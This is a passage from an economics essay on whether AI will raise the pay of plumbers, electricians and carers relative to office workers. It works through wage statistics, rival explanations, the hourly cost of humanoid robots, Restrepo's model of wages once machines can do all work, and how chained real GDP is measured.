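| Private education and health | $36.67 | +2.0% | +1.9% |
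| All private industries | $38.00 | +3.1% | +0.7% |

Construction pay rose by 1.7 percentage points more than pay in professional and business services, the largest group of office industries. But pay rose by 1.0 point less in education and health than in professional and business services, and by 0.1 points less in "other services", which include repair shops, laundries and hair salons. If a general scarcity of hands-on work had caused the gap in construction, pay in these industries should also have risen faster than professional pay. Pay in restaurants and hotels did rise faster, by 0.9 points, but they added hardly any jobs.

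The Baumol account still fits the data poorly when managers and supervisors are left out. Construction's lead over professional services narrows to 1.1 points, and education and health fall 2.1 points behind. The rapid growth of low-paid home care explains almost none of that shortfall, since its share of jobs in private education and health rose only from 6.6 to 6.8 percent.

Industry averages mix cognitive and manual work. Professional and business services include cleaners and security guards, construction firms employ estimators, and almost half of the jobs in the "other services" category are in religious, civic and professional organisations. The survey leaves out self-employed people, including many hairdressers and plumbers.

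Averages can also mislead when firms stop hiring beginners. In the information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, pay rose almost as fast as in construction while the number of jobs fell by 4.2 percent. If the missing workers were all beginners who would have earned 60 percent of the average, their absence alone would raise average pay by 1.8 percent. AI could therefore raise average pay in cognitive jobs at first, which would hide part of any relative gain for hands-on workers.

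Most real wages fell. Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent over roughly the same period, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Real wages rose about 1 percent in construction and fell about 1.6 percent in education and health. The job counts are less certain than the pay figures, because the Bureau later cut its September and October estimates by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

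### Electricians, plumbers and other building trades

Some construction trades are doing much better than others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes hourly pay by type of contractor, and the next table shows how it changed for nonsupervisory workers over 11 months.

| Type of contractor | February 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofing | $31.81 | $34.32 | +7.9% |
| Electrical and wiring | $38.63 | $41.36 | +7.1% |
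| Plumbing, heating and air conditioning | $38.83 | $40.75 | +4.9% |
| Painting | $29.36 | $30.51 | +3.9% |
| Power and communication lines | $42.85 | $44.30 | +3.4% |
| Home remodelling | $33.31 | $33.63 | +1.0% |
| Finish carpentry | $30.19 | $29.68 | −1.7% |
| All private industries | $30.89 | $31.94 | +3.4% |

Part of the electricians' raise may come from overtime. Their average week grew from 39.0 to 40.2 hours, and if employers paid time and a half for all the extra hours, overtime would account for about 1.5 points of the 7.1 percent. In plumbing, heating and air conditioning, average hourly earnings rose 5.6 percent over the year to February 2026, according to a slightly later Bureau figure republished in YCharts' *US Construction, Plumbing and HVAC Contractors Average Hourly Earnings* (2026).

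A separate Bureau survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), measures pay by occupation rather than industry and shows much weaker wage growth. Median pay in May 2025 was $63,190 for electricians and $63,790 for plumbers, each up only 1.3 percent in a year, according to *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), a summary of the survey by the staffing firm Amtec. But the survey excludes overtime and combines answers from three years. It also ends in May 2025, so it misses most of the period in the table.

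Construction pay does seem to have grown faster during that period. Wages and salaries in the industry rose 2.4 percent in 2024 and 4.3 percent in 2025, according to Construction Citizen, which cites the Bureau's Employment Cost Index. That index holds the mix of jobs constant. FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Construction* (2026) shows that annual growth in hourly pay for construction workers below supervisor level rose from 4.2 percent in October 2025 to 4.9 percent in February 2026 and was 5.2 percent by October 2026.

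Whether tradespeople earn more or less than average depends on whether the average is the mean or the median. In May 2025, the mean wage in construction and extraction occupations was $65,360, below the national mean of $69,770, but the median was $59,550, well above the national median of $50,980. Very high salaries in other occupations pull up the national mean, so the median is the better guide to what a typical electrician gains or gives up by choosing the trade.

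### From pay to prices

Higher pay for plumbers makes repairs more expensive relative to other things only if pay rises faster than both their productivity and prices in general. Suppose wages make up half of a repair firm's costs, pay rises by 4.7 percent as in construction, other costs rise by 3.7 percent with inflation, and each job takes as long as before. The firm has to raise its prices by 4.2 percent. A $300 repair goes up by $12.60, but only about $1.50 of that is above consumer price inflation.

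The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for care. If wages make up 80 percent of a care agency's costs and rise by 2.0 percent, total costs rise by 2.3 percent, which is less than inflation. Care could still become more expensive for families, for example if the government cuts subsidies, but rising pay for carers would not be the cause.

A direct test is to divide the Bureau's consumer price index for a service, such as haircuts or household repairs, by its index for goods. Tariffs complicate the comparison because they raise the price of imported goods, which lowers the ratio even if service workers are no more productive. The ratio was also rising before AI, so only a clear acceleration would suggest that AI had added to the Baumol effect. The earlier figures for cars imply that maintenance became 1.9 percent more expensive relative to new cars each year from 1950 to 2016, so a rise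 of 2 percent in 2026 would be a continuation of the old effect.

### Separating the rival explanations

Several other forces could raise tradespeople's pay at the same time as AI. They would benefit different workers, so comparing whose pay rises can help distinguish some of them.

| Explanation | Where pay should rise fastest | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Baumol effect from AI | All hands-on work, including hair and care | Gains in only a few trades |
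| Data-centre construction | Electricians, cooling technicians and pipefitters, mostly near building sites | Equal gains far from any site |
| Immigration policy | Trades and regions with many foreign-born workers | Equal gains where few workers are immigrants |
| Retirements | Trades with many older workers, gradually | A sudden acceleration |
| Post-pandemic catch-up | Jobs whose pay had fallen behind | Gains that continue after the old gap has closed |
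| Interest rates | Trades that depend little on borrowing | Strong pay growth in home building while rates are high |

The most direct evidence concerns data centres. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, and the training organisation NCCER surveyed 1,830 respondents in July and August 2026. *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) reports that 28 percent had worked on a data centre in the past year, and that 49 percent of those, or about one in seven of all respondents, said the work had increased wage pressure. Contractors found electricians hardest to hire, followed by heating and cooling technicians, pipefitters and welders, all trades that a data centre needs.

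*The labor market doesn't just have a skills gap* (Stoller, 2026) reports a finding by the job site Indeed that blue-collar jobs in data centres pay 42 percent more per hour than all other postings. This probably overstates the premium for a given skill, because the other postings include cashiers as well as electricians. In one trade behind the data-centre boom, building power and communication lines, pay rose no faster than the private-sector average, even though data centres need a great deal of electricity.

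Danco forecast that data centres would draw technicians away from home repair. Between October 2025 and October 2026, specialty trade contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 101,000 jobs (3.6 percent), while those working on homes lost 36,000 (1.5 percent). Remodelling firms raised pay by only 1 percent. Low pay growth and falling employment together suggest that customers were ordering less work, probably because high interest rates made building and renovation expensive. If workers had been leaving for better pay, firms that work on homes should have had to raise pay more to keep the rest. The pay figures end nine months before the job figures, so competition from data centres may have reached home repair since then.

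Immigration policy is harder to rule out as a cause. Levanon (2026), chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, notes that the working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration had kept the labour supply growing through 2024. According to Rainey, the American labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November 2026. In the AGC survey, 29 percent of all respondents and 42 percent of those in the South reported some effect of immigration enforcement in the previous six months. Macrina Wilkins of AGC estimates that foreign-born workers hold about a third of construction trade jobs. Roofers' pay rose even faster than electricians', although roofing has no special connection to AI. A loss of immigrant workers may be the reason. Comparing electricians' pay across regions, by distance from data-centre sites and by share of foreign-born workers,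 would help separate the effects of data-centre construction and immigration policy.

Retirements reduce the supply of skilled workers for years, but they happen too gradually to explain why wage growth in construction almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. A post-pandemic catch-up could have happened that quickly. Construction workers below supervisor level earned 18.5 percent more than their counterparts across the private sector in August 2024, 19.1 percent more in August 2025 and 21.0 percent more in August 2026, according to AGC of America's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2024-2026* (2026). If wages were only catching up, the premium should level off near its pre-pandemic value. Unemployment in construction barely moved over those two years, from 3.2 to 3.1 percent, so workers have not become much scarcer across the industry.

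Demand for care is rising in several countries, independently of AI. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) finds that health and social care employment has grown three to four times as fast as total employment since the end of 2023 in the United States, Britain and Japan, with weaker growth in the euro area. Haver Analytics attributes the growth mainly to ageing populations and pandemic backlogs. These figures cover only employment, so they don't show whether British or Japanese carers' pay is catching up with office workers'. In the United States, home health care employment grew by 4.4 percent in the year to October 2026. Home health and personal care aides, the country's largest occupation at 4.3 million, still earn far less than average, and the pay figures for education and health show no sign that they are catching up.

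The data centre building boom raises electricians' pay only while it continues, and that increase could reverse quickly if investment fell. A Baumol effect, by contrast, should persist as long as cognitive output keeps growing faster than hands-on output.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The relative wage of trades workers also depends on what happens to office work. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

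The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, that share hardly changed. This is better evidence of an AI effect than the total gap is, because it compares industries that use AI widely with others.

The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations for at least the early part of the decline. Core white-collar industries began losing jobs in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). At that time, AI could do little office work without close supervision. The 2005 to 2019 growth trend is also a high benchmark for a country whose working-age population has stopped growing, although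 slow population growth does not explain why other industries kept adding jobs.

The estimate also appears to count jobs by industry rather than occupation. Its 31.9 million jobs closely match total employment in finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services. If that is the definition, the count includes office cleaners but omits accountants who work for hospitals. Combined employment in these industries was about 50,000 higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. Temporary help agencies added 74,000 jobs, so the other employers together still cut jobs slightly. Even so, the steep decline stopped during a year in which AI became much better at office work.

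Over the same year, employment fell by 1.1 percent in computer systems design, was flat in accounting, and rose by 1.9 percent in legal services. If AI were simply replacing office workers, these industries would probably have had more similar results. Law firms may be using AI to take on more work, or they may be slow to reduce staff.

### Are people moving into the trades?

Electrical contractors employed 1.119 million people in December 2025, 1.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026). Their workers' pay rose about five times as fast as employment over a similar period. One would expect this when demand jumps in a trade that takes years to enter.

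Wilkins told Green that higher pay mostly moves the same electricians from one employer to another. More than eight in ten firms in the AGC survey had raised base pay by at least as much as they had the year before, yet 87 percent had openings for hourly craft workers. Half said candidates lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences. Some of those candidates may be displaced office workers, but the survey does not identify their previous jobs.

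If more people move into the trades, apprenticeship enrolment should rise years before employment of qualified workers does, and a surge would be a reason to expect weaker pay growth later. Enrolment has to be compared with the number of people leaving. The United States had about 757,000 employed electricians in May 2025. If 3 percent retire each year, about 23,000 apprentices have to qualify annually to keep the number steady, and the intake has to be larger because some drop out.

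Stoller quotes the head of Indeed, who believes that too few young people are preparing to replace retiring tradespeople and blames the low status of the work. Low enrolment may also reflect a shortage of training places. Leiden, Kiernan and Artze-Vega (2026) found in *Breaking the Bottleneck* that demand for work-based learning in Colorado already far exceeds supply, though they did not study the trades specifically. Applications and waiting lists would be better evidence of interest than enrolment alone.

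### How large is the change so far?

Some commentators doubt that there is a blue-collar boom. In *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, Guastella (2026) points out that unemployment is about 4.7 percent among workers with no college education and 2.7 percent among college-educated workers. He adds that the pay of workers without degrees has not risen relative to that of graduates, and that more than a third of the new jobs in a recent report were in low-wage sectors such as food service.

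A Baumol effect concerns changes rather than levels, so the difference in unemployment does not count against it. Guastella himself accepts that unemployment among workers without degrees is lower than it has been in decades. His point about pay is stronger, and the weak pay growth in care supports it, although education is only a rough guide to who does hands-on work. The November figures also do not look much like a general boom. Rainey reports that construction added 8,000 jobs, but leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000.

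Relative pay would have to rise about 11 percent a year to reach, by 2030, the 51 percent gain in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. Relative to pay in professional and business services, construction workers' pay rose 1.7 percent in the year to October 2026, and pay in education and health fell 1 percent. One year of industry averages cannot distinguish the mildest scenario, in which pay hardly diverges, from no effect at all, because a drop in the hiring of beginners can shift average pay by as much as construction workers gained.

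## How robots limit what hands-on workers can charge

In the two-sector models discussed so far, hands-on pay can keep rising as long as cognitive output grows. In practice, every rise in a plumber's pay makes it more worthwhile to build a machine that does plumbing. The robot cost ceiling is the cost of having a machine do the work a person does in an hour, and the person's hourly wage cannot stay above it for long. Most hands-on work has no such ceiling yet, because no machine can do the job at any reasonable price. How soon a ceiling appears, and how low it is, will determine how long AI can keep raising hands-on pay.

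### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's owner pays for the machine, its upkeep, its energy and the people who supervise it. Adding these up per working hour and dividing by the robot's speed gives the cost of a human-equivalent hour:

robot cost ceiling = (P/(T × H) + U/H + E + W/n) / s.

P is the purchase price, T is the number of years the robot lasts, and H is the hours it works each year. U is yearly upkeep and E is the energy cost per hour. W is a supervisor's hourly wage, n is the number of robots per supervisor, and s is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

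Suppose a $50,000 robot lasts four years, works 3,000 hours a year and costs $5,000 a year to maintain. It works at half a person's speed, and one supervisor on $30 an hour looks after five robots.

1. The purchase price, spread over 12,000 hours, comes to $4.17 an hour.
2. Upkeep adds $1.67, and electricity perhaps 10 cents.
3. A fifth of a supervisor's time adds $6, for a total of $11.94.
4. The robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so a human-equivalent hour costs about $24.

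An employer compares the robot's cost with the full cost of a worker. If payroll taxes and benefits add 25% to the wage, a $24 ceiling on the full cost limits the wage to about $19.

The next table uses list prices from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). It sets yearly upkeep at a tenth of the price and keeps the other assumptions the same. It shows only what the work would cost if these robots could do it.

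| Robot | Price | Half human speed | Quarter speed | Tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X Neo | $20,000 | $17 | $34 | $84 |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | $19 | $38 | $96 |
| Example above | $50,000 | $24 | $48 | $119 |
| Agility Digit | about $200,000 | $59 | $118 | $294 |

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so the two right-hand columns are more realistic for most tasks. Long hours partly make up for slowness. If the $50,000 robot worked 6,000 hours a year at half speed, the ceiling would fall from $24 to $18.

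A robot's speed and need for supervision matter more than its purchase price, which is what news reports focus on. At half speed, even a free robot would cost $12 per human-equivalent hour, and nearly all of that would go to the supervisor. If the supervisor has to be on site, their wage is likely to rise along with other hands-on pay, which would also raise the limit on what workers can charge. If the supervisor and worker earn the same wage, the $50,000 robot is cheaper than a person once that wage passes about $20 an hour. But if each supervisor can look after only two half-speed robots, an hour of supervision replaces only an hour of work, so the robots aren't worth buying at any wage.

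Supervisors can also steer robots remotely from a screen, which turns a hands-on job into a cognitive one. If an operator in a poorer country earns $8 an hour and steers a single half-speed robot, the human-equivalent hour costs about $28, even though the robot does nothing by itself. Displaced office workers could take such jobs too, and the less they can earn elsewhere, the lower the ceiling on what hands-on workers can charge.

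### When the ceiling limits pay

If a robot costs $24 per human-equivalent hour but often fails, workers can charge more than $24 an hour and still compete with it. Suppose it completes 56 percent of its jobs and a person has to redo the others from the start. The employer pays for every robot attempt, plus a person's wage for the 44 percent that fail, so trying the robot first saves money only if the wage is above about $43 an hour (24/0.56). At a success rate of 99 percent, the threshold falls to about $24. Some failures also cost far more than the wasted time. If one robot plumbing job in a hundred causes a flood that costs $5,000 to repair, floods add $50 to the average cost of a job.

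Robots that do only part of a job can raise workers' hourly pay. Suppose a repair takes a plumber four hours at $50 an hour, so the labour costs $200. A robot takes over the carrying, cutting and cleaning up, which is half the work, for $48. The plumber finishes in two hours and, if customers still pay $200, earns $76 an hour after paying for the robot. Plumbers can do twice as many repairs, so they may have to charge less to find enough customers. Their hourly pay still rises if the price falls by less than 26 percent, which is plausible in a trade with a long waiting list.

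If the robot can later do the other half of the job too, the whole repair costs $96, and a plumber competing with it can earn only $24 an hour. Pay can rise until shortly before it collapses, so rising pay in a partly automated trade is poor evidence that the trade is safe from automation.

The ceiling also depends on how many robots there are. While they are scarce, their owners can charge almost as much as a person would and keep the difference. Wages fall only when robots do so much of the work that employers no longer need everyone at the old wage. A half-speed robot that works 3,000 hours a year does about three quarters of a full-time worker's job. Replacing the 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in the United States would take about 5.7 million such robots. That is more than all the industrial robots in the world's factories, which number 5 million according to IFR's *Five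 Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. (IFR is the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.)

### What robots can do

Most factory robots repeat a programmed movement and could not work in a home. Rivière and Denain reviewed robots that act on their own and sorted tasks by how close they were in February 2026 to paid use. The table gives some of their results.

| Task | Stage | What robots had done |
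|---|---|---|
| Picking goods in a warehouse | Paid work | Over 99 percent reliable, close to human speed |
| Delivering food | Paid pilots | Real deliveries in small zones |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Tidied unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Limited in the lab | Separate parts of the job |
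| Connecting cables inside a computer | Limited in the lab | Plugged cables into ports that are easy to reach |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | Positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |

Robots do best where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them, as a warehouse can by keeping its shelves in the same place. A plumber has to work with the plumbing that is already behind the wall. The cable task in the table is probably the most like plumbing, because it involves a cramped space and poor visibility. No robot had attempted that task in full.

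Since then, robots have improved most at coping with unfamiliar places, thanks to general-purpose models that learn from large and varied data before any training on a specific task. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence showed how much that variety matters. When it left out data that other robots had collected in many different places, the rate at which its model followed instructions in unfamiliar conditions fell from 94 to 33 percent. Such a model can also run on another company's robot. Robot.com's wheeled humanoid, which packs orders and loads boxes, uses Physical Intelligence's AI, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026).

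In September 2026 the humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced. The robots had practised the same three tasks elsewhere but had never seen these homes or the toys, towels and bedding in them. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying a living room meant putting away all of 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned no credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. The same system without general pretraining succeeded in 9 percent of trials.

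The robots succeeded 67 percent of the time at making beds but only 40 percent at tidying toys, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). They were also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a video that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes. Failures and slowness both raise the ceiling on what hands-on workers can charge. At a fifth of human speed and a 56 percent success rate, the $50,000 robot in the example would compete only with people who cost more than about $107 an hour.

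### Paid work

Agility's Digit, which moves plastic boxes in warehouses, has the longest working record of any humanoid. It has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., equal to a year's work by 32 full-time employees. At one site in Georgia, where the logistics company GXO pays for it as a service, Digit lifts boxes from mobile robots onto conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Toyota and the parts supplier Schaeffler are also customers. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that upcoming versions will be able to work alongside people.

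Humanoid robots are still a tiny business. Agility earned $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and had an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that the company has orders worth more than $300 million for its next model, Digit 5, but that the first customers will not get access until 2027. GXO also plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

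Simpler machines often do better than humanoids in paid work. Rivière and Denain describe robots from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of the towels met the quality standard. Commercial laundries handle thousands of identical towels, so the robots didn't have to handle the mix of clothes in a household's laundry.

Paid robot work in homes has only just begun. Hart reports that in May 2026 the San Francisco company Gatsby started charging $150 for a humanoid robot to clean an apartment. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) describes a €26-an-hour service with a waiting list. These prices are weak evidence of the limit on what hands-on workers can charge, because a start-up with investors' money can charge less than the work costs. They also don't show how much of the cleaning a remote operator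 does. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) notes that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often require remote operation, and that the business case is weak, particularly in industry.

Many advertised home robots are not yet available. 1X takes pre-orders for the Neo at $20,000 or $499 a month, but by late November nobody had confirmed a delivery to a customer. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tuesday Labs is taking deposits on a $20,000 robot that it plans to deliver in 2028 or later, and that Tesla has begun making production-quality units of its Optimus. Tesla aims to deliver them to outside customers around the end of 2027. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a cheaper machine that costs $1,688 and learns tasks from its owner.

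IFR counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that humanoid shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, since IFR leaves out robots shorter than 140 cm. Most of the recent shipments went to factories, laboratories and schools, and much of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Few of these robots are replacing tradespeople. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady growth rather than a sudden surge.

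### Where wages end up if machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn in an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing. For physical work, computers control machines, and he counts the energy they use along with the computing. The amount of any kind of work done is

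X = L + Q/α,

where L is hours of human work, Q is the computing devoted to that work, and α is the computing it takes to replace one human hour. Restrepo assumes that α is eventually finite for every kind of work and that total computing grows without limit.

Machines then take over all bottleneck work (the work that growth depends on), at least in part, and wages converge to the value of the computing that would replace the worker. Wages stay above zero because computing has other uses. If the computing and energy for an hour of robot plumbing could produce $15 worth of something else, a human plumber saves the economy $15 an hour and earns that much. The plumber's wage then stops growing, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo thinks that some work growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay entirely with people, but that it will pay less than the value of the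 computing that could replace them, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

The robot cost ceiling becomes Restrepo's limit once robots need no supervisors and making them takes only energy and computing. In his model, wages can reach that limit in two ways. If machines can do the work but computing is scarce, wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful but machines lack the know-how, workers earn a premium on the last task that only they can do, and lose it abruptly when a machine learns that task. Hands-on work looks more like the second case, because robots that had the skills and worked at half human speed would already compete with many workers at current robot prices. However, the drop in wages would probably be spread over several years, because building millions of robots takes time.

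Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn more with AGI than they did without any automation. He reasons that otherwise some of them could leave, set up an economy without AGI and produce what they used to. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this helps today's workers, who start from an economy that is already partly automated. They add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the breakaway economy has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Even if workers gain as a group, a single trade such as plumbing could still lose a lot.

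Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year around 2000, but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. However, they also show that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, so AI can still progress quickly when chips improve slowly. They make a stronger argument about cost, citing a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. The study found that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Employers may likewise keep plumbers long after a robot can fix a leak in a laboratory.

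Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about α, the computing needed to replace human work. If no amount of computing can replace people in some essential physical task, the wage for that task has no ceiling, and workers keep a positive share of income. In his numerical example, the amount needed is finite, but replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. The two kinds of work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one. With computing growing by 22 percent a year, machines could take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. By his equations, the hands-on wage rises about 3,000-fold between those two points.

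The 80-year gap comes almost entirely from guesses about how fast computing will grow and how much of it physical work needs. If computing tripled every year, the gap would be about 15 years. Bara's figure for physical work, 10²¹ operations per human hour, also looks much too high. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs a model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots. Such a model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, it processes. Even at 1,000 tokens a second, it would need about 2,000 times less computing than Bara assumes. The computing that robots need is therefore unlikely to be what protects plumbers. Plumbers are safer because robots still lack the skill and because somebody has to build the robots.

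### Ways to use fewer skilled hours

Wages can face a similar limit without robots if customers can get the same result another way. AI guidance could be the first such alternative, because it needs only a phone or a camera. Suppose a qualified plumber can do a job in an hour. A less-trained worker who earns $22 an hour can do it in an hour and a half with an AI system monitoring the work and explaining each step. The plumber then spends six minutes checking the result. Sending the less-trained worker is cheaper if the plumber earns more than about $37 an hour.

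AI guidance lets more people do skilled work, so it reduces a trained plumber's advantage and may raise the pay of less-trained workers. It could also crowd trades that years of required training have protected. Licensing laws would still stop an unlicensed worker from doing a job alone, and guidance through a camera can't give a worker the feel for how tightly to turn an old valve. But if the law only requires a licence holder to approve the work, one plumber could oversee several helpers.

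Prefabrication moves work from the building site to a factory. Suppose fitting a bathroom on site takes 100 hours of skilled work. A factory can build the same bathroom as a finished unit with $1,200 of labour. Transport and lifting cost another $1,500, and 10 hours of work remain on site. If materials cost the same either way, the factory version is cheaper once site workers earn more than $30 an hour. Factories suit robots better than building sites do, so this $30 ceiling on site wages could fall as ordinary industrial robots improve, even if humanoid robots are never used in houses.

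Better product design can reduce the need for repairs or make them easier, and cheap goods can make them pointless. If a new washing machine costs $400, a repair that takes two hours and a $60 part is worthwhile only if the repairer charges less than $170 an hour. If automated factories cut the price of a new machine to $200, the limit falls to $70. The Baumol effect therefore hurts some of the repairers it might seem to help, because it makes repair more expensive relative to replacement.

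Redesign and prefabrication mostly affect new buildings and equipment. If 1 percent of a country's homes are new each year, about 90 percent of homes will still have their old walls and awkward pipes in a decade. Plumbers who install bathrooms in new apartment blocks will therefore face limits on what they can charge sooner than plumbers who repair old houses.

### How far AI research could shorten the gap

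Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than AI because their bodies limit them. But if AI makes cognitive work abundant, that includes robotics research, which could help end the scarcity of hands-on work.

The Helix 2.5 results support this to some extent. Helix 2.5's general pretraining used recordings of people, which are far easier to collect than recordings of robots. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure gathers about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or almost six years of recordings a day, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing for training. Simulation can also replace some physical testing. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison of robot models by the Toyota Research Institute that used 47,000 simulated trials and only 1,800 real ones.

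However, pretraining still left robots failing 44 times in 100, down from 91, and reaching 1 in 100 would require cutting failures by another factor of 44. Rare failures are also slow to study, because researchers need hundreds of attempts to tell a 99 percent success rate from a 98 percent one, and simulators may be least accurate about the conditions that make robots fail in real homes, such as a corroded joint or a wet floor.

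Suppose that, at today's pace, it would take 15 years to have enough capable robots to cap plumbers' pay: seven for research, three for testing in real homes and winning approval, and five for building factories. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the wait falls to 8.7 years. Making research a hundred times faster would save only about seven and a half more months, because the other steps would still take eight years. To bring the wait below five years, AI would also have to halve the time for those steps. The example probably exaggerates the delay somewhat, since some steps can overlap and robots may eventually help to build robots.

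Making enough robots could alone take several years. If companies ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 and double shipments every year, they will have shipped enough to replace the country's home care aides in 2032. If shipments triple every year, they will reach that total in 2030. Both dates assume that every robot goes to this one occupation and can do the job. For hands-on work as a whole, even if production grows very fast, there will probably be at least several years between when robots can do the work well enough and when they are common enough to cap pay.

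### What this means for someone starting an apprenticeship

The displaced analyst in the earlier example could earn $40,000 a year in a warehouse, or $30,000 a year during a four-year apprenticeship and $60,000 a year after it. Suppose that from some year onward, robots eliminate the pay gap between the trade and the warehouse job.

| Years from the start until robots remove the trade's advantage | Apprentice's total gain over warehouse work |
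|---|---|
| 4 | −$40,000 |
| 6 | $0 |
| 10 | +$80,000 |
| 20 | +$280,000 |

A gap of ten years is therefore enough to make an apprentice's training worthwhile, even if the trade doesn't stay safe for a whole career. Warehouse work, the alternative, is also exposed, since robots already do paid work there. If warehouse pay fell to $30,000 after two years, the apprentice would break even about eight months after qualifying instead of two years after. The jobs that displaced office workers can enter most quickly are often the ones robots can learn most easily, so crowding and automation may lower pay in the same jobs.

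AI guidance could reduce the benefit of an apprenticeship sooner than robots do. If it held pay for qualified workers to $50,000 while warehouse pay stayed at $40,000, the apprentice would not break even until the eighth year. Repair work in old buildings, where mistakes are expensive and every job is different, seems a better choice than repetitive installation in new ones.

Robots may also affect training before they affect qualified workers' pay. Apprentices often start with carrying, cutting and cleaning up, which are simple enough for robots to take over first. A firm that buys a robot for these tasks has less reason to hire a beginner, much as some offices now hire fewer juniors. Qualified plumbers would then become scarcer and better paid for a time, while aspiring plumbers would find fewer apprenticeships.

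## How cheap cognitive output appears in growth and price statistics

As long as hands-on work remains scarce despite robots, AI can multiply cognitive output many times while official economic growth slows to an ordinary rate. This would result from the way statistical agencies add up different products, even if they made no mistakes. Average inflation could also look ordinary while repairs became much more expensive and reports much cheaper.

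### How chained real GDP is built

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use, and real GDP is that total with the effect of price changes removed. Nobody can add a thousand reports to a thousand repairs without deciding what each is worth. Chained real GDP weights each product by its current share of spending and updates the weights every period. With s for a share of spending, g for growth in quantity, R for cognitive work and N for hands-on work,

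growth of real GDP = s_R × g_R + s_N × g_N.

If cognitive work accounts for 30 percent of spending and its output grows by 10 percent, while the output of hands-on work grows by 1 percent, real GDP grows by 3.7 percent.

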